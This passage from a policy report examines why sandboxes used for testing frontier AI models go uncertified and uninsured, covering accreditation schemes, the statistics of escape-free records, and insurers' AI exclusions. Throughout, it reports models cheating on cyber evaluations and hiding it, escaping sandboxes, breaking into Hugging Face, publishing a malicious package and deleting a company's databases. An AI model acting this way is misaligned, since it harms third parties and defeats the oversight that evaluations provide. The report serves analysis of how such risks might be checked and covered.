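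Since then, evaluators have written much more about how to run a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations, including those in which a language model marks the answers. According to AISI, this voluntary guidance explains how to make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep appropriate logs. China has had a national standard for testing large models since February 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), with metrics for understanding and generating content. China's version of the laboratory rules is CNAS's *Accreditation criteria for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2018). A Chinese laboratory could in principle seek accreditation for tests of ordinary ability, but tests of whether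 a model can attack a network are harder to standardise.

Accreditation bodies have also begun to consider AI as a testing tool. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), a bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, offers guidance to certifiers and laboratories that use AI. It adds no new requirements but explains that existing ones may already apply, because they do not depend on a particular technology. A laboratory that used a language model as its grader would presumably have to validate it like any other method.

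The models have become harder to measure over the same period. In 2024, AISI mentioned a concern that AI systems might in future fail particular tests through manipulation. By July 2026, it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Better guidance has made evaluators more consistent, but their scores can still be misleading.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, draw the same distinction between competence and validity. Showing that someone can apply a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion. A technician might follow the instructions for a drug test perfectly, yet the test might still miss the drug. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose when no validated method exists for a question. They add that neither the criteria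 nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet. Given CREST's scheme, that claim is a little too strong for security testing, but it still seems right for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Developers also doubt that general rules fit their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST, the US standards institute, to extend the existing standards with distinct guidance for testing general-purpose AI.

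Immature science is a good explanation for why no certificate shows that a frontier model is safe, and a fair one for why there is none for graders. It is a poor explanation for the lack of a containment certificate, because engineers have long known how to check whether a computer can reach the internet, and penetration testers have an established accreditation. Evaluators may not have regarded the sandbox as a major hazard. The security section of AISI's 2024 article is mostly about protecting secrets through code names, restricted access and regular penetration tests. These measures keep intruders out, but an evaluator can have all of them and still leave its models a way to attack third parties.

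### Constant change and secrecy

Test methods change quickly. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, with someone judging its answer to a question. Current models use tools and work through many steps. A standard for the older tests would have needed few rules on network isolation, because the model only produced text.

Formal certification tends to be slow. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took an average of six months to a year. The roadmap also warns that certifying a process can make it harder for a firm to update its methods. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because AI systems change constantly.

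This objection is strong against a certificate that lasts for years whatever happens, but weaker against one that applies to a named configuration and lapses when that configuration changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something close to this for audits in general. The arrangement may suit a sandbox better than a model, because the evaluator decides when to change the sandbox. An evaluator could keep the same network rules while testing ten models and have a program compare the running system with the approved one every morning. Any difference would suspend the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

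Secrecy makes inspection harder, because developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements don't protect privacy well enough, especially for evaluators. In a 2024 article, for example, AISI asked for guarantees that developers will not log its tests, since a developer that kept the questions could train a model on them. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, so an outsider may not know which party is responsible for the sandbox.

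An inspector of a sandbox would need less secret information than an inspector of a model, because network diagrams, access lists and an hour operating the sandbox reveal nothing about a model's weights. The inspector might still see hidden answers or newly discovered software flaws on the same machines, but financial auditors and penetration testers already handle sensitive material under contract. The UK government also mentions a pilot by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined of secure enclaves, protected computing areas in which an evaluator can examine a system without seeing everything in it. Certification is therefore still possible, though secrecy makes it more expensive and limits what a certifier can publish.

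### Who would pay for a certificate?

Few organisations would buy a certificate for a frontier AI test environment. The UK government counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market, and probably only a handful test frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes participation in third-party assessment as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

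Certification is more expensive per firm when few firms apply, because much of a scheme's cost is fixed. Suppose that writing the requirements, training assessors and setting up an appeals process costs $2 million. Each firm's share would be $2,000 if 1,000 firms applied but $200,000 if only ten did, and inspections would cost extra. Singapore is avoiding this problem by charging no fee, which may be sensible for a new market, though someone still has to pay the assessors.

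The developer usually pays for the evaluation as well, which creates a conflict of interest over the findings. The developer also doesn't bear all the damage when containment fails. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some of the damage fell on a company that had no say in how much OpenAI spent on the sandbox. A developer that weighs its own costs against its own benefits will therefore tend to buy too little protection for outsiders. Reputation and possible lawsuits correct some of this, but not necessarily all.

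The law has not created much demand either. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets evaluators earn a state designation but does not require developers to hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual third-party audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, but an auditor could complete one without testing every sandbox's network settings.

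Certificates can exist without a legal duty. CREST created its scheme because members reported that their customers wanted better information about AI testers, and AIUC-1, a private standard for AI products, developed around insurance. Those markets have many buyers who cannot judge a supplier themselves. Frontier evaluators, by contrast, have a few expert customers who can negotiate privately, and some evaluators gain recognition by direct agreement. FedScoop reported that the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, selected Scale AI as its first authorised third-party evaluator.

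Weak demand is probably the main reason nobody certifies containment. The technical knowledge was available, but the people who would have benefited most from a certificate would have had no part in buying or selling it. The evidence is circumstantial, because no one seems to have tried to sell such a certificate and failed.

Government help has so far not included checks of evaluators' equipment. The UK government considered improving AI assurance by certifying the people who do it, certifying their processes or accrediting their firms. It judged the market not yet mature enough for the last two options and decided to start with people. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium the government set up will work on a code of ethics, a skills framework and access to information, which could all help evaluators do better work.

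### How much can a clean record prove?

An evaluator without a certificate might instead cite its record of thousands of tests without an escape. This record is limited statistical evidence, even if every run was independent and someone would have noticed any failure.

If each run has the same chance p of a containment failure, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the bound, there would have been less than a 5% chance of n runs without a failure.

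| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Even if 100 test runs produce no escapes, the true rate could still be one escape in every 33 runs. At that rate, an evaluator running 10,000 tests a year would have about 300 escapes.

The rule is more encouraging for graders. If experts check 300 randomly chosen scores and find no mistakes, an evaluator can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%. The evaluator can afford to repeat this check for each new model. It only works if the experts can recognise a wrong score, which is harder when the model has hidden its cheating.

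In a real example for containment, Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. With only three cases, chance alone allows a rate as high as about one in 18,000 (the 95% upper bound). The count is also uncertain. The three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs instead gives one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. If a reviewer notices only half of all failures, the upper bound from a record with no observed failures doubles.

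The larger problem is that the runs were not independent. Many of them probably shared machines, network settings and software, so a fault in one run would have been present in others. Running 1,000 tests on the same network may therefore provide little more evidence about such faults than running one.

Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size. For n runs in total, with m on each setup, the effective size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the results of runs on the same setup. Suppose the 141,006 runs used 100 different setups, with about 1,410 runs on each. If r is 0.01, the effective size is about 9,300 runs. If r is 0.5, it is about 200. These values are invented to show how strongly the effective size depends on shared causes. With an effective size of 200, a record with no failures would only rule out failure rates above about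 1.5%.

Runs can also influence one another directly. In AISI's incident, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The formula does not handle this well because the risk changes as testing goes on.

Testing alone cannot show that a system has a very low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of calculation to software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls.

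Adding barriers does not avoid the calculation. Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each fail once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure once in 100 million attempts, but only if the failures are independent. Confirming independence at such low rates takes about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli made a similar point about systems that run several versions of a program in case one fails. With a sandbox, independence is also doubtful because a model that gets past the first barrier may use what it learned to attack the second.

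*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similarly modest conclusion. If a system has worked for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work for another t hours is only about 50%. The calculation treats all failure rates as equally plausible at first, then updates on the clean record. The chance of surviving a further s hours is then t / (t + s), which is one half when s equals t. On this reasoning, after a year without an escape, the chance of an escape in the following year is still about 50%. Good evidence about the design could justify more confidence than the record alone does.

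If a typical escape would do little damage, evaluators might accept a rate of one in 10,000 rather than one in a billion, and 30,000 independent runs could support that claim. The difficulty is greatest for rare escapes that could do serious damage, which are also what an insurer would most want to understand.

### Why a record does not carry over to a stronger model

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but the rate depends on the model as well as the sandbox. The rate can be split into the chance that a model tries to get out during a run and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

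Suppose an older model tries to escape its sandbox in one run out of 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those attempts succeeds. It escapes about once in a million runs, so an evaluator should expect no escapes in 10,000 runs. From that result, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the escape rate. A newer model in the same sandbox makes an attempt in one run out of ten, and one attempt in ten succeeds. It escapes about once in 100 runs, which is more than 30 times the upper bound. The statistics were correct, but the bound applies only to the older model.

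Both parts of the rate can change sharply between models. In Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than three other models did. The chance of success depends on skill, so the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents found in its connected services could have been there for years without affecting a weaker model's record. Longer tasks add to the risk, since a run that lasts for days gives a model more opportunities than a ten-minute one.

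A newer model can also be safer. Opus 5, for example, was safer than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replica exercise. But an evaluator learns this by testing the model, so the evaluator needs a secure sandbox before the test starts. AISI's outdated decision on internet access shows the risk of relying on past experience.

Some evidence does carry over. If a machine has no direct or indirect connection to an outside network, a model running on it cannot use one, however clever it is. An inspector can confirm that there is no connection by examining the machine and everything attached to it, without estimating how often a model will misbehave. Each connection that remains makes the safety claim depend more on the model's skill.

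### Certifying the configuration first

Assessors can certify parts of the assurance infrastructure before anyone can certify that a model is safe. Kalkar and colleagues recommend starting with what assessors can already verify, such as expertise and documented quality management, and adding validated test methods as they appear. The UK government similarly considers accredited certification of management systems the most feasible near-term form of conformity assessment for improving AI assurance firms.

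For containment, it matters whether a certificate covers a process or a configuration. A process certificate might require an evaluator to review internet access before every test. A configuration certificate would require someone to try to reach the internet from the test machines and record the result. Irregular could have had a good review process and still misunderstood what Anthropic expected, but the result of a connection test does not depend on what either company believed.

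The UK government worries that certifying assurance processes too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist. This concern is reasonable for grading methods, where experts disagree about how to count cheating. It applies much less to checking whether a machine can connect to a public website. Engineers can usually agree on whether a particular connection is open, even though they may disagree about how much isolation a test needs.

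A stricter sandbox can make a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access to make its test realistic, and a model without the tools that attackers download may appear less dangerous than it is. A certificate that banned every outside connection could therefore prevent some containment failures but make the test results less accurate. Evaluators could reduce this problem by putting copies of the tools inside the sandbox, as OpenAI has done with web pages for training, though the copies may leave out something a real attacker would find.

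Even a configuration check would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A careful inspector might have asked why OpenAI's supporting software needed a connection to an online machine, but the answer could have been sensible at the time.

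## Why do insurers avoid frontier AI and its testing?

When an inspector misses a flaw like the one at OpenAI, somebody has to pay for the damage. Insurers cover such costs in many industries, but only for certain risks. In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria that are still used to decide which risks private insurers can cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in October 2025. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the US policy institute CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria outright, had serious difficulty with five and passed one. CSIS lists two of the failures as maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, which means that the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer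 does. It gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

That assessment was about AI in general business use. Testing frontier models raises the same difficulties, though not to the same degree.

### Five conditions for insurance

Insurers price policies using past claims, and AI has produced few. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published claims record for any of the specialist AI policies it studied. Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot's false answer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so insurers have no typical claim on which to base a price. For testing, the public history is little more than the containment failures of 2026, and no insurance claim from them appears to be public. Older cyber claims are a poor substitute because attackers now exploit software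 flaws much sooner. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, as CSIS reports.

Insurers also need losses to be largely independent, so that a claim from one customer does not mean claims from all of them. A defect in a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products) could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Testing has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because several evaluators use Inspect and three developers had the same fault, which came from Irregular.

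Insurers need a limit on their worst-case loss. A policy limit caps what an insurer pays to one customer, but the possible total across all customers grows as more of them adopt the same model. The damage from a single test can also vary widely. Fifteen systems ran the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, but a package hidden in popular software could reach far more systems.

An insurer must know what caused a loss, because the cause determines which policy applies and whose insurer pays. In the Irregular cases, blame could fall on Anthropic's instructions, Irregular's network or the model. If a victim had sued both companies, each company's insurer could have blamed the other.

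The last condition is that moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay, is limited. Insurers usually control it by checking what customers do. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and concluded that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data on it. An insurer would find it especially hard to know whether an evaluator had switched on its monitor for a particular run. But evaluators could lose customers after a public failure, which gives them their own reason to be careful, so this condition is probably less of an obstacle than the others.

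### What a shared cause does to the price

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. Its expected annual loss is $10 million (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million), whether or not the losses are connected.

If the losses are independent, the number of claims follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. The insurer receives 19 claims or fewer in at least 99.5% of years, so the 99.5th-percentile loss is about $19 million. If one cause triggers all the losses together, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the other 1%, so the 99.5th-percentile loss is $1 billion.

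European rules use this percentile to set how much capital an insurer must hold. Holding this capital costs money because investors expect a return on it. If they expect 8% a year, the two cases lead to very different premiums.

| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99.5th-percentile loss | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | About $9 million | $990 million |
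| Yearly cost of that capital | About $0.7 million | About $79 million |
| Premium per policy, before other expenses | About $10,700 | About $89,200 |

Few customers would pay $89,200 a year to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. To charge less, the insurer would have to hold too little capital, and it might then fail if everyone claimed in the same year.

A percentile can also fail to show the risk of many losses from a shared cause. Suppose each policy has a 0.9% chance of an independent loss, and there is a separate 0.1% chance of an event that affects all 1,000 customers. The expected loss is still about $10 million, and the 99.5th-percentile loss is about $18 million, slightly less than in the fully independent case. But the insurer has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of losing $1 billion, and it would probably see no evidence of that risk in ten or twenty years of claims.

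Evaluators are also harder to insure because there are few of them. With ten independent policies instead of 1,000, the expected loss is $100,000, but the 99.5th-percentile loss is one full claim of $1 million, which is ten times the expected loss rather than about twice. An insurer could avoid this problem by insuring evaluators alongside unrelated businesses, as long as a flaw in a test harness would not affect those businesses too.

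Insurers already worry that a single AI failure could cause many losses at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* Single failures in ordinary technology have already caused large losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses from an outage at one major technology provider in November 2025.

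### How insurers are excluding AI

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. Lawyers call any resulting cover "silent" because the insurer neither promised it nor ruled it out. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) advises businesses that these policies still cover many AI losses. An evaluator with an older policy may therefore have some cover that neither it nor its insurer planned.

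Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026 (described by Verisk in Insurance Journal, 2026).

| Form | Part of the policy | Losses it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
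| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Every frontier language model fits this definition. The exclusion applies to injury "arising out of" such a system, so an insurer could try to deny a claim even when a person's mistake also contributed to the injury.

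W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, went further with an exclusion for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so on its face it could deny a policyholder cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was involved. In July 2026, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. These exclusions would fit a containment failure more closely than the existing forms do.

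Insurers must file new wording with state regulators. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Reported approval rates differ widely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a figure of more than 80% of requests from The Information, a technology news outlet. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big “I”, a US association of insurance agents, cites an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1% from Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings. The two sources may cover different insurers, and many of the filings Insuraviews counted may have been awaiting a decision. Both accounts indicate that regulators seldom refused exclusions.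 When they did, common reasons were overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them by July. He defended the exclusions by arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk might refuse to sell the policy at all. That argument is reasonable for a bakery with a chatbot, which keeps its cover for fires and falls, but it is less helpful to an AI evaluator, who loses cover for its main risk.

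Competition may slow insurers' move to exclude AI, because a rival can win customers by keeping AI coverage in its policies or offering it for an extra premium. According to PYMNTS, specialist AI policies offer limits of $2 million to $50 million.

### What 55 threats and 26 products reveal

Leung and colleagues examined how insurers treat particular AI threats, using public documents dated up to May 2026. They listed 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss, mostly taken from the security catalogues of two non-profit organisations, OWASP and MITRE. They compared these with 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six ordinary types of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions.

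Three people independently coded each of the resulting 1,430 pairs as affirmative (the product expressly covers the threat), silent (the wording leaves it open), excluded, or no public position. AI models helped them find sources and check for consistency, but people made the final decisions. When the coders still disagreed after discussion, they used the more cautious code.

They found no public position for 969 pairs. Of the other 461, they coded 243 as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. From these results they sorted AI threats into four tiers:

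- Several insurers expressly cover some threats, such as false statements by a model, copyright infringement and a gradual loss of accuracy.
- Older policies leave others unclear, such as employees using AI tools without permission.
- Some insurers exclude threats that others are willing to cover, so these exclusions reflect a commercial choice more than a limit of insurance.
- A few threats fall outside ordinary private insurance. They are agents with a dangerous combination of access, deliberate false claims about a company's AI, and the dependence of many companies on a few foundation models.

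Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the only new problem for insurance, but agents with dangerous access are more relevant to a test environment. Such an agent can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside, so an attacker can trick it into sending the data out. Leung and colleagues advise removing one of these three kinds of access before seeking insurance, since the danger comes from the system's configuration and not simply from bad luck. An insurer would probably take the same view of a sandbox with an open route to the internet.

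The 243 affirmative codes make up 53% of the pairs with a known position, but that share overstates how much cover a typical business has. The coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even though the contract might say otherwise. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count an upper bound. The share also depends on which products were chosen, because more than half of the 26 were AI products. A start-up's policy counts as much as an ISO form that any US insurer using ISO wording can adopt. The coders gave the ISO exclusions only three "excluded" codes, for the threats that the wording directly captures, but a court might apply it to many more.

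A table that the Geneva Association adapted from Aon gives a much bleaker picture. It lists 14 AI risks against eight ordinary types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. A company that buys only ordinary policies should expect to be closer to this result than to the 53%.

Public documents also cannot show how an insurer would treat a real claim. Large customers negotiate their own wording, and for some exclusions the coders had only press summaries. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products cover a gradual loss of accuracy, which caused none of those incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Insurers may prefer threats that they can define and measure easily. Escape from a test environment was hardly a public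 issue when the evidence was collected, and none of the 26 products is specifically for evaluators.

### What cover do the developers have?

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times the maximum of OpenAI's cover, from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, has said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the providers of frontier models.

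Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business sets up and owns to insure itself. If OpenAI put $500 million into one, it would have money ready for claims and could buy reinsurance through it. Without reinsurance, however, the captive would pay every claim with OpenAI's own money. A captive also provides no outside insurer with its own money at stake and a reason to inspect the sandbox.

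There is no public information on how far any of this would pay for damage from a test. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing disclosures that models have got round network and sandbox restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law, so the company regards such behaviour as a financial risk. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the request. If OpenAI did agree, an insurer might refuse to reimburse it because the contribution would be voluntary, unlike court-ordered damages.

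Developers also limit their liability through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If an evaluator tested a model under similar terms and had to compensate a third party, the evaluator could recover little from the developer. The cap would not protect the developer against a claim by the third party, who never signed the contract.

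### Who pays if a test damages a stranger's system?

Suppose an evaluator mistakenly leaves a sandbox connected to the internet, and a model deletes another company's records. No evaluator's insurance policy appears to be public, so we can only infer from general descriptions of the usual types of policy how they would apply.

| Policy | Why the insurer might pay | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
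| Technology errors and omissions, or professional indemnity | The evaluator made a mistake while providing a service | The policy excludes AI, or covers only claims by clients |
| Cyber | The policy includes claims by others after a security failure | Nobody broke into the evaluator's own systems |
| General liability | The model accidentally injured someone or damaged physical property | The loss is only data, or the policy has an AI exclusion |

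Technology errors and omissions insurance seems the best fit. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* by the US law firm Fenwick, it has traditionally covered negligence in providing technology products and services. A badly configured sandbox is that kind of mistake. Professional indemnity is similar cover for professional services in general. But Fenwick also reports that some insurers are declining to cover AI outputs or adding exclusions for AI errors to such policies. An exclusion as broad as Berkley's would leave an evaluator's policy covering almost nothing, because everything the evaluator does involves AI.

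Fenwick describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for AI risks so far, but it may be a poor fit for an evaluator. Infosecurity Magazine points out that cyber policies are written for attacks by an intruder, whereas the coding agent that deleted the software company PocketOS's databases had valid credentials. In a containment failure, the intrusion is into the victim's systems, so the victim's own cyber policy may pay, and the victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the evaluator. AI cover within a cyber policy can also have a much lower limit than the policy as a whole, such as $500,000 in a $5 million programme.

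General liability insurance is the least promising. Over the past two decades, ISO has added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to its standard form, and deleted records are such a loss. CG 40 47 would be another obstacle if the insurer had adopted it.

Coverage could depend heavily on how the victim words the lawsuit. A complaint about careless network management resembles a claim for ordinary professional error, whereas a complaint about a rogue AI could prompt the insurer to invoke an AI exclusion. Both would describe the event accurately, and courts have not settled how broadly these exclusions apply.

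Liability policies generally do not cover harm that the policyholder intended or expected. If an evaluator tells a model to attack something, an insurer might argue that the evaluator caused the damage on purpose. The evaluator could reply that it intended to attack only a fictional company. This reply seems strong for the Irregular cases, in which Anthropic believed the machines were offline. It is weaker where an evaluator deliberately grants internet access, as AISI did, although letting a model download tools does not amount to letting it attack strangers. After the disclosures of 2026, any evaluator will also find it harder to claim that it did not expect such behaviour.

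Contracts between evaluators and developers could create another gap in coverage. Liability policies often exclude obligations that a policyholder has only because it agreed to them in a contract. If the evaluator had promised to repay all of a developer's costs after an escape, its insurer might cover the victim's $2 million in damages but not the developer's $5 million in lost work. Outsiders cannot tell how common such promises are.

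A specialist AI policy may not solve these problems. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the policyholder cannot explain. An evaluator may have promised to keep an unreleased model secret, and may be testing it because nobody yet understands what it can do.

### Can insurers use the results of AI evaluations?

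In June 2026, Gallagher Re argued that current evaluations are not fit for underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what price. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) cites Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, as saying that evaluations show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many would fail together. A high score on a set of fixed tasks does not show any of this, and it may overstate the model's abilities if developers have tuned the model to the test.

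Gallagher Re also objects to restricted releases. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos model. AISI tested the model and published results, but Gallagher Re wants wider independent access. Pocock warned that without it, insurers may add a charge for uncertainty that has little to do with the actual risk. As a broker, Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in information that would help the market grow, but the measurement failures of 2026 support its doubts about scores.

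Global Reinsurance lists what the broker wants evaluators to measure, including how consistent a model's decisions are, how it fails, and how likely connected failures are across many users. Some evaluators already do related work. Anthropic's replica exercise, for example, measured how often different models took a severely harmful action. An insurer would still need to estimate the financial losses implied by those rates.

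Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes the missing steps. An underwriter needs a measurement that predicts how often losses occur, then an estimate of how much they cost, then a way to add them up across customers. Joerg Proeve, the insurance adviser who wrote the article, has seen no public demonstration of all three steps together. He also warns that an insurer which evaluates its own customers' AI lacks independent evidence.

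Others think insurers should not wait for this evidence. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, proposes that insurers require good risk management as a condition of cover and charge less for better practice. It follows the model of cyber insurance, where applicants answer detailed questions about their security. For an evaluator, the conditions might include live monitoring and a record of every outside connection. An insurer can require these without knowing the exact chance of an escape.

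The history of cyber insurance gives this proposal only partial support. Proeve recalls applicants who said they used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but often had not set it up properly. Insurers began checking such answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover more than on security. Insurers could reward good risk management in AI testing, but if they relied on a questionnaire alone they would mostly reward confident answers, so they would need someone to inspect the sandbox.

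Insurers may also have a reason not to look for weaknesses in a customer's network. Proeve explains that an insurer that finds one and does nothing about it may itself face a claim. Customers worry that an insurer will use what it learns against them in a dispute.

The lack of evidence and the lack of cover therefore reinforce each other. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk excludes it or offers a low limit. Without the prospect of a lower premium, the evaluator has less reason to pay for an inspection or a certificate, so it produces less evidence. Few policies also mean few claims, so the insurer knows no more about the risk when the policy comes up for renewal.

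Claims would provide evidence slowly in any case. AISI found no harm from its own incident, so even a fully insured evaluator in its position might have had nothing to claim. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, similar to the US database of aviation safety reports, and considers it the cheapest of its four recommendations. If evaluators also reported escapes that did no damage, insurers could start counting failures years before the first lawsuits ended.

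## How do other industries approve their test equipment and software tools?

An insurer that doesn't trust a questionnaire about a sandbox could ask for someone to approve the sandbox itself. Other industries already approve the equipment they use to support their safety claims. For example, engineers who certify an aircraft's software also have to justify relying on the programs that checked it.

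| Scheme | What led to it | Who pays | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation software tools (DO-330) | The spread of software in aircraft, under airworthiness law | Aircraft or equipment maker, or the tool's supplier | A change to the tool or to the system it runs on |
| Car software tools (ISO 26262) | The car industry's need for its own version of a general safety standard | Car or parts maker, or the tool's supplier | A new version or a new use |
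| Flight simulators (Part 60) | Airlines' growing use of simulators in place of aircraft | Airline or training company | A modification, a move, a missed inspection or a safety directive |
| Toxicology laboratories (Good Laboratory Practice) | Careless and fraudulent safety studies in the 1970s | Company that wants its product approved | No advance approval, but government inspections |
| Cryptographic modules (FIPS 140) | US laws on government computer security | Maker of the module | A change that affects security, or the passing of five years |
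| Medical devices in the EU, such as breast implants | A European directive of 1993 | Maker of the device | A substantial change, or expiry after at most five years |

### Aviation: what could the tool's error do?

RTCA, a US non-profit, and its European counterpart EUROCAE write the main standards for software in aircraft. The first dates from 1982. The current one, DO-178C, appeared in 2011 along with DO-330, a separate standard for qualifying tools. Neither is compulsory. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts them as one way of meeting the airworthiness rules in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), but a company that chooses this way must follow it in full.

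Many tools need no qualification. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs it only if it replaces, shortens or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. Most projects leave their compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) unqualified, because they test the software it produces.

If a tool needs qualification, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the harm an error in the tool could do and on the level of the aircraft software. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic and level D if its failure would have minor effects. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, sets out the resulting TQLs, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

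| What the tool's error could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
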